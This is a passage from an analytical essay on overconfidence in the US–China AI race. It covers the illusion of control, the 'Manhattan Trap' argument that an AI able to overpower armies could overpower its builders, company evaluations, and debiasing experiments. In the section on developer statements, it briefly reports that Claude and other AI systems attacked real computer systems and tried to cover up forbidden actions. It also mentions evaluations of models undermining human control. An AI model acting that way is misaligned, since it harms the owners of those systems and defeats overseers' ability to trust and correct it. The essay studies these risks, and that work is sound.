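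Company leaders have given similar warnings. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites several from 2021 and 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China to get ahead, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called the American position "relatively precarious". In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

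Fear seems more common than confidence in these statements, but the speakers had reasons to sound afraid. Arbel and Tokson describe lobbyists who used the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. But a politician launching a national plan has good reason to sound sure of success.

A government's stated goal may be a better clue to its motive than its tone. A government that only feared losing could accept parity, whereas a goal of unchallenged dominance rules parity out. But a government that trusted no agreement might also seek dominance out of fear of defeat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement in a press release by the White House (2025) fits either reading. He said winning was "non-negotiable" and would protect both prosperity and security.

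There is less evidence about China's motives. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted the kind of AI that would let one country dominate the world. It seemed more interested in particular uses of AI, and AI was one of its many priorities. It wanted China to lead in AI, but a country can want to lead without expecting to dominate the world. Tang Jie's remark that the gap with America may be widening doesn't suggest overconfidence either.

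A US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence for its claims that China intended to do the same. If the commission was wrong, it had overestimated China's ambition, and following its advice could have given China a reason to start racing.

### Critics who doubt the prize

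Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line and AI development has none. A leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals through published papers, departing staff and copying. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and therefore where to put their effort. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. On this view, a country could make its victory last only by conquering its rival or permanently crippling it.

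If they are right, confident and frightened actors both overestimate how much a temporary lead matters, whether they hope to gain one or fear falling behind for a while. Correcting that mistake would weaken both motives for racing.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, but they expect AI to spread more easily. They also say a lead could last if AI began to improve itself exponentially, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. METR's findings since they published in May 2026 weaken that part of their argument, because they suggest that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

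Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also rejects a single finish line and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre keep the idea of a race but divide it into five. They argue that America's lead in the most advanced models is narrow and that its position is weaker in adopting AI in the military and the economy and in supplying it to other countries. They want both sides to avoid the fifth race, in which each cuts corners on safety.

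Their argument could make an American official less confident of winning, but it might not make that official more willing to settle. They warn that losing could mean giving up global leadership to Beijing, and most of their advice is about competing better, though they also recommend limited cooperation with China, such as sharing information about AI accidents. An official who accepted the warning but ignored the advice to cooperate would have replaced confidence in winning with fear of losing as a reason to race.

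### Races against overrated rivals

Fear can rest on a misjudgement too. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first, and Stafford and colleagues cite this fear to help explain why the Americans accepted the risks of testing it. Germany never came close to building a bomb, as American investigators learned from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944. Germany surrendered the following May, but the Americans still tested their bomb in July.

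The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany had no bomb to match, but hardly anyone followed. By then the scientists had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union. If fear of Germany had been their only motive, many more of them would probably have stopped.

In the missile gap of the late 1950s, the Americans likewise kept building after they learned that they were ahead, and Soviet leaders knew that their own boasts about missiles were false. If each side had put its chance of winning an arms race at 40%, each should have accepted a guaranteed share of as little as 16% of the prize under square-root utility, which would have left plenty of room for a deal. Mutual optimism therefore can't explain this race. Secrecy and distrust explain it better, because the Soviet Union was hiding its weakness and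 neither side could easily check what the other had.

In both cases, the race continued after the original fear was corrected. By then, large programmes had budgets, staff and political backing, and the people running them could find new reasons to continue.

### How fear could turn into overconfidence

A government might start racing out of fear and become overconfident afterwards. In *The Rubicon Theory of War*, Johnson and Tierney (2011) argue that people compare their options fairly openly before making a decision. After committing, they focus on carrying out the plan, become less open to contrary evidence and more likely to overestimate their control over events, and grow overconfident. *Crossing the Rubicon*, an International Security policy brief on the theory, warns that this change in thinking makes war more attractive and encourages risky military plans.

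The theory doesn't require fear to cause the decision, but it shows how fear of losing and confidence in winning could both contribute. Suppose a government puts its chance of winning an AI race at 55% and thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival would honour an equal split. With square-root utility, nothing for the loser and no other downside to racing, this distrust lowers the chance of winning needed to justify racing from 71% to about 50%, so the government races. If it had trusted its rival completely, it would have accepted the split.

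Now suppose that committing to the race raises the government's estimate of its chance of winning to 75%. Inspectors then find a way to guarantee that both sides will keep the agreement, which raises the break-even probability back to 71%. The government still refuses, because its estimate is above the break-even probability. Distrust started the race, but overconfidence now prevents a settlement that the same guarantee would have made possible earlier.

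If this is how AI races develop, people surveyed when they are already racing will show much overconfidence that did not cause them to start. Cooper and colleagues had the same difficulty with business owners, whom they questioned only after the businesses had opened. Remarks by American leaders seem to fit the pattern, since Wang called the country's position precarious in 2023 and the White House said in 2025 that the race was America's to win. But these were different people with different audiences, and AI programmes involve so many decisions that it is hard to say when a government or company committed to racing.

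Commitment can't cause all overconfidence. The men in the diamond wargame ranked themselves far too high before the game began, and taking a side was enough to bias the predictions of the students in the lawsuit experiments before they started bargaining.

Tierney's later work complicates the theory. In The International Security Podcast's *Fatalism and War*, he argues that when war seems near, leaders often come to believe that forces beyond their control are driving events. This fatalism can spare them blame for a bad outcome, and it makes war more likely when they also think they have only a brief opportunity to act. A leader could feel powerless to prevent a war but confident of directing it. According to Mateusz, many advocates of an American AI race say that China will race whatever the United States does. A government that believes this has no reason to find out whether China would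 accept limits, even if it has only modest hopes of winning.

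## Confidence in controlling powerful AI

An actor gains from winning an AI race only if the AI it builds does what it wants, so its decision to race also depends on how confident it is that it can control that AI.

### Finishing first and staying in control

Suppose an actor estimates its chance of finishing first as p and its chance of controlling its AI if it does as c. If losing control is as bad as losing the race, the actor should race only when p × c exceeds its break-even probability, which is 0.71 for an equal split under square-root utility. An actor that is 90% sure of both has a combined chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it races. If it is still 90% sure of finishing first but only 70% sure of control, the combined chance is 0.63, so it takes the split.

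Modest overestimates of the chance of winning and the chance of controlling the AI can combine into a large one. If each chance is really 75%, the chance of both winning and keeping control is 56%. An actor that overestimates each by 10 percentage points will put the combined chance at 72% and race.

Doubt about control can also make a deal possible between rivals who overrate their chances of winning. If two rivals each think they have an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64% of the prize. If each also sees a 20% chance of losing control of its own AI, each would accept about 41%.

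Losing control could be much worse than losing to a rival, since it might kill everyone. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −1, the actor who is 90% confident of winning and 90% confident of controlling the AI values racing at 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, barely more than the split. If a disaster is worth −2, racing is worth only 0.63.

These calculations assume that AI built under an agreement would be safe. If the actor thinks control is equally likely with or without a race, c reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, and the actor again races whenever p is above 0.71. Doubt about control therefore favours an agreement only if racing makes control less likely. If the chance of control is 95% under an agreement and 70% in a race, and a disaster is no worse than losing, the actor should race only if it is at least 96% sure of finishing first.

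### Langer's lottery tickets

The best-known evidence that people overestimate their control comes from experiments that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes one in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. The experimenter let 27 of them choose their ticket and handed tickets to the other 26. Just before the draw, Langer asked how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

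In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for tickets in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Those who had learned gradually were also more confident that their original ticket would win.

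Langer thought that choice, involvement, familiarity and competition all make a game of chance feel like a game of skill. She tested familiarity with a raffle of 26 tickets, some of which carried letters of the alphabet (Chodzyńska, 2020). She tested competition by having people bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet almost 50% more when their opponent seemed less confident, according to the reference entry *illusion of control*.

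The finding about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who chose a ticket may have liked the player on it, or feared they would regret giving away a winner. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either picked three lottery numbers or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 5.49 and 5.45, respectively. None of the first nine experiments found that choice made people more hopeful.

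In some later experiments, people looked for a prize hidden in one of several boxes, and a minority of those who chose a box thought it more likely to win. But when Klusowski and colleagues asked for ratings before and after the choice, they found that these people had already favoured that box, so choosing it had revealed their false belief but hadn't created it.

Earlier attempts had also failed. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four experiments all failed to reproduce the findings of Langer and another group. Clark and Wohl accept that choice alone changes very little, but still think it is one of several things that can strengthen a belief that a game involves more than luck. Most of the failed replications tested choice, so they provide less evidence about the other three cues.

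### Whether AI developers have the same illusion

All four cues are present in AI development. Developers choose how to train their models, work on them for months, use them every day and compete against rivals they may consider careless. But if the finding about choice in Klusowski and colleagues' experiments carries over, choosing a method wouldn't make a developer more confident in it. Developers would already be confident, because people who think they can control powerful AI are more likely to try to build it.

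Past success may also add to a developer's confidence. If its models have behaved well so far, it might expect the next one to behave well too. Laboratory evidence on early success is mixed. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* reports four studies in which people felt most in control when their successes came early and then became less frequent, and a fifth that found the opposite.

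The illusion of control may also be weaker when much is at stake. Klusowski and colleagues kept their lottery prize at 20 cents in two experiments because earlier research had suggested that the illusion is more likely with stakes of 50 cents than with stakes of $5. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* notes that the illusion is also less reliable when people gamble repeatedly. This finding is less reassuring for AI, because a developer might have only one chance to keep control of a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human).

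A lottery is a poor model of AI development because developers influence how their systems behave. People with no control over an outcome can err only by thinking they have some. Collins's *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes research by Gino and colleagues suggesting that people with a lot of control may underestimate it. Poker may be a closer comparison because skill affects the result, but Clark and Wohl report that poker players still tend to overestimate their skill.

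Langer's experiments therefore show how someone could become overconfident about controlling AI, but they give little reason to assume that developers are.

### How a race can spoil its own prize

Even an actor that judges its own skill correctly may overrate its chance of control if it forgets what racing does to that chance. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence also implies that the race is extremely dangerous. Their argument takes no position on how likely loss of control is overall. It runs as follows:

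1. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. An AI that could overpower any army could also overpower the country that built it, so losing control would be catastrophic.
3. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly. If it improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and intervene.
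4. Sudden improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working.
5. Competition also pushes states to move resources from research on control to research on capabilities.

Loss of control is one of three barriers that Katzke and Futerman think a country must get past to win. The other two are that a rival might attack to stop the project and that the few people in charge of the AI might use it to seize power at home. If a country has a 90% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of getting past each of the three barriers, its chance of getting the prize it wanted is only about 66%. With square-root utility, it should prefer an equal split of the prize to racing.

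The third step of the argument is the weakest, because a country could also gain a lasting advantage by pulling ahead gradually, if its rivals failed to react or could not catch up. Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely, but a gradual lead would leave more time for work on control.

A country or company with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on safety, but overconfidence about control can stop it from doing so. The American official in the earlier example believes the United States is eight months ahead, with a standard deviation of 12 months. If nobody is offering a deal, the official puts the chance of finishing first at 75%, and spending four months on safety would lower it to 63%. If a disaster is no worse than losing, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of control by about a fifth, for example from 70% to more than 83%. On the same assumption, an official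 who already puts the chance of control at 90% would never accept the delay, because even perfect safety wouldn't make up for the smaller lead.

Katzke and Futerman also answer that a country far enough ahead to slow down safely might provoke an attack from a rival that saw no other way to avoid defeat. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down. This argument is probably too simple, since a nuclear-armed leader could deter many attacks, and a rival might not realise how far behind it was.

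Doubt about control doesn't always lead to restraint either. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States goes ahead because that is the smaller risk, even though it knows it is endangering humanity.

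Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could prevent this. They give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But the payoff for racing alone is low because they assume that racing is dangerous. A country sure that it could control its AI might value sole possession at more than 10, and would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

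### What developers say about control

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

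This is confidence about what is possible if people act well, and it is compatible with thinking that they may not. Amodei also writes that developers need to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that no safety incident caused the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

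A company certain that it could control its next model would have less reason to accept such a delay. But the delay may set the company back less than it seems, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low.

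Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make AI safe. He adds that Amodei has to believe this claim, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to raise safety standards across the industry. That gives Amodei a motive to be overconfident, but his belief could still be true.

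In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the Anthropic team studying how models work internally has moved away from trying to understand them fully, towards research likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues. Both teams may have changed priorities because the work had become more urgent, so the changes don't necessarily mean they had lost confidence.

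According to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

Many other AI researchers share these worries. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics have said that the survey's framing was biased towards alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that 40% of respondents in the same survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The respondents were judging AI in general, and people who worry about that may still trust their own laboratory, much as the business owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey rated their own chances above those of similar businesses.

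A laboratory that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to race even if it considers AI very dangerous, because it would rather take the risk itself than let them take it. Two laboratories can each think they are the more careful one, and this overplacement can cause a race even if both doubt that anyone can reliably control AI.

Developers' forecasts of their own safety work could show whether they are overconfident, but few are public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes one from February 2026, when the company had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build a better system for testing its safeguards against misuse. It finished in October 2026. One success can't show that the company's forecasts are well calibrated, and improving a test is much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

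In public, those racing to build powerful AI seem more doubtful than certain that they can control it, yet they continue to race. That doubt may not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in controlling AI could make companies and governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have made people trust nuclear deterrence too much.

Greater doubt might not end the race either. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

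## Trials of methods for correcting overconfidence

Researchers have found easy ways to reduce overconfidence, but they tested these methods where much less was at stake than in a race to build powerful AI. To help prevent a race, a correction has to lower rivals' estimates of their chances of winning, and making people less certain in general may not do that.

### A two-minute briefing

Friedman's survey of NATO officials, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, included a randomised trial. Before answering, 689 officials read an account of how earlier cohorts had been overconfident, and 643 others did not. The account showed the earlier officials' calibration curve and explained that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain of every answer. Officials took two minutes on average to read it.

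The officials who read the account had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower scores are better). Their answers were also closer to 50%, on average 23 percentage points away instead of 28. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain in accuracy to this extra caution.

The briefing left a lot of overconfidence, since a score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time. If the briefing lowered an official's estimate of the chance of winning a race by the same five points, from 78% to 73%, an official with square-root utility would still turn down an equal split.

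Each official took the survey only once, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted. It also didn't test real decisions, in which people think harder and have more to lose. Friedman adds that the officials may have been unusually open to correction because they were in a classroom. According to Dartmouth, the colleges later added the training to their core courses.

Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they consider likely as having a probability closer to 60% than to 90%. A leader who estimated a 90% chance of winning and applied this rule would accept an equal split. But the rule is based on the average errors of survey respondents. It would have made the Canadian intelligence analysts less accurate, because they were already too cautious.

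### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In their lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues tested a correction on people who had a side to defend. The participants were 98 MBA students, and the money they won or lost in the negotiation counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. After reading the case file, both students in 23 of the 49 pairs read that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling. They then had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

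| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among the pairs who made lists, the defendant predicted the higher award about as often as the plaintiff did, so the bias had disappeared on average.

In the pairs who made the lists, the size of the remaining gap no longer predicted how long the students took to settle, so the lists may have done more than make the students more accurate. Thinking about their own weaknesses may also have made them more conciliatory, or they may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The sample is also small, and Hippel and Hoeppner found a much weaker effect when they repeated an earlier experiment with the same case.

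In earlier research, Babcock and Loewenstein had simply told people about the bias, which changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. These people expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Friedman's officials also received little more than a warning, yet they improved. One likely reason is that they had no opponent to blame. The briefing also gave them a specific instruction, to move every answer towards 50%. Litigants who hear that people favour their own side still have to work out which evidence they themselves have discounted, and writing a list makes them look for it.

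A general warning could even make a race more likely, because a government that learned that rivals tend to overrate themselves might dismiss the other side's confidence as bias. Asking officials to write down how the rival could win seems more promising. But officials can list only the weaknesses they know about, whereas the students could see the whole case.

### Practice with scores

People rarely learn from their bad predictions unless someone keeps a record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that experts take full credit for judgments that turn out well and explain away the rest. Forecasting tournaments make explaining away a bad forecast harder, because participants give probabilities that events will happen by a fixed date and receive a score afterwards.

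The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a one-hour online course on cognitive biases. Those forecasters then made better forecasts than the ones who had not taken it. Friedman reports that some of the project's training had lasting benefits, which have not yet been shown for the two-minute briefing. Kelly and Mandel also improved intelligence analysts' accuracy with a course of six videos.

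Tournament forecasters are not perfectly calibrated either. Events that the project's participants considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. The participants had no programme to defend, unlike an official who has spent years arguing that the country can win.

AI systems could offer another outside estimate. They already compete in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and officials could check a system's record before consulting it. Even a system with a good record would lack secret information about each side's progress, and its answers might be biased if one of the rivals built it. The two sides could reduce the risk of bias by agreeing on the wording of a question and putting it to several systems from both countries. Neither side should tell the systems which answer it hopes for, because chatbots readily supply arguments for a user's view.

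### Evaluators inside AI companies

A company's rivals can't score its unreleased models, but an outside evaluator embedded in the company might be able to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff received company equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require some redactions.

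Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR assessed Anthropic's research speed. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of how fast its training methods were improving and details of what was holding progress back. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the central estimate.

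In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

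Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

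*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

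### Whether a rival could rely on them

In principle, an evaluator could examine a strong side's secret evidence and publish only the conclusion, helping that side prove its strength without revealing its methods.

The present arrangements don't yet do this. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether its models are safe, which could correct overconfidence about control but gives little information about who will win. METR did measure Anthropic's progress, but against the company's own past. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The reason may be that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. A rival would need the same measurement of both companies to know whether it was behind.

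It would also need to trust the evaluator. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These disclosures are a reason to trust METR more, but they also show how much an evaluator depends on the company it judges.

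Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make few standardised claims about safety and researchers lack settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Capability is easier to measure, but rivals would still have to agree on which capabilities matter.

American companies could share an evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. A Chinese company has less reason to trust an American organisation, and would probably want evaluators approved by both governments. Even a trusted comparison could make close rivals race harder if it came without an offer to share the gains.

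### A worked judgment

An official can combine several of these methods without access to anyone's secrets. Suppose an American official feels 90% sure that the United States will stay ahead in AI. "Ahead" is too vague to score, so the official asks whether the best public American model will still beat the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's combined index on 31 December 2027. The official also considers the alternative, that a Chinese model has matched or passed the best American one. Considering both outcomes together should reduce the tendency to say yes to whichever one the question mentions.

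The official then looks up how long the lead has lasted and finds that American models were ahead on this index at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. To avoid treating three out of three as certainty, the official follows a standard rule for short records and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of five, or 80%.

Next, the official lists reasons why the estimate might be too high. Chinese developers might find a method that needs less computing power, or American companies might keep their best models private. Faster research at American companies is a reason it might be too low. On balance, the official lowers the estimate to 75%.

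The official also guesses what a Chinese counterpart would estimate, say a 40% chance that China catches up, which leaves America 60%. The counterpart may be biased, but also knows more about China's unreleased models. Giving that view a third of the weight produces a final estimate of 70%. The official has to revise their own estimate as well as imagine the rival's, because estimating competitors' scores alone barely affected people's choices in the experiment by Cain and colleagues.

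Leading on an index is different from winning a race, so the official also has to estimate the chance of winning in each case. Suppose the official thinks America would have an 85% chance of winning if it were still ahead on that date, and a 25% chance if it were not.

| Stage | Chance that America is still ahead | Chance that America wins |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 90% | 79% |
| Past record | 80% | 73% |
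| Reasons for doubt | 75% | 70% |
| The rival's likely estimate | 70% | 67% |

If the official has square-root utility, the loser gets nothing, and racing has no other downside, the official would have refused an equal split at first but would now accept one.

The figures of 85% and 25% are the weakest part of this exercise because there is no record of past AI races to check them against. If the official had put the first figure at 95%, the final chance of winning would have been 74%, and the official would still have refused.

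The later score can also mislead. If America is still ahead at the end of 2027, the first impression of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the final estimate of 70% gets 0.09, so the hasty answer looks better. If the true chance was 70%, the first impression would average 0.25 over many such questions and the final estimate 0.21. The official would therefore need to answer dozens of questions with earlier deadlines to learn whether the method works.

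### When less certainty doesn't help

Moving an estimate towards 50% corrects overconfidence about winning only if the estimate was too high. An underdog who followed Friedman's advice would become more confident of winning and demand a larger share.

The advice can also create overplacement when more than two companies compete. Suppose four evenly matched companies each correctly put their chance of winning at 25%. If each moved its estimate a fifth of the way towards 50%, slightly more than the officials in Friedman's trial moved theirs, the four estimates would rise to 30% and add up to 120%. A company that knows nothing about its rivals should start from one divided by the number of companies competing instead of 50%.

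A leader may also have reasons to resist a correction. Suppose two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 80%, and one then lowers its estimate to 55%. With square-root utility, a deal becomes possible, but the rival that lowered its estimate gets no more than 36% of the prize, because the other will not accept less than 64%. If both had lowered their estimates to 55%, they could have split the prize equally. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to lower its estimate, or to hide its own doubts and bluff.

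Confidence can also be useful inside an organisation, since overconfident people worked harder in team experiments by Bruhin and colleagues. A leader could encourage staff in public and keep a more sober estimate in private, but this is difficult if the advisers who prepare that estimate are among the staff the leader is trying to encourage, or if they fear that expressing doubt will seem disloyal.

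Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy because the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism. The colleges in the survey gave officials individual feedback on their anonymous answers, and every cohort said this kind of feedback was new to them.
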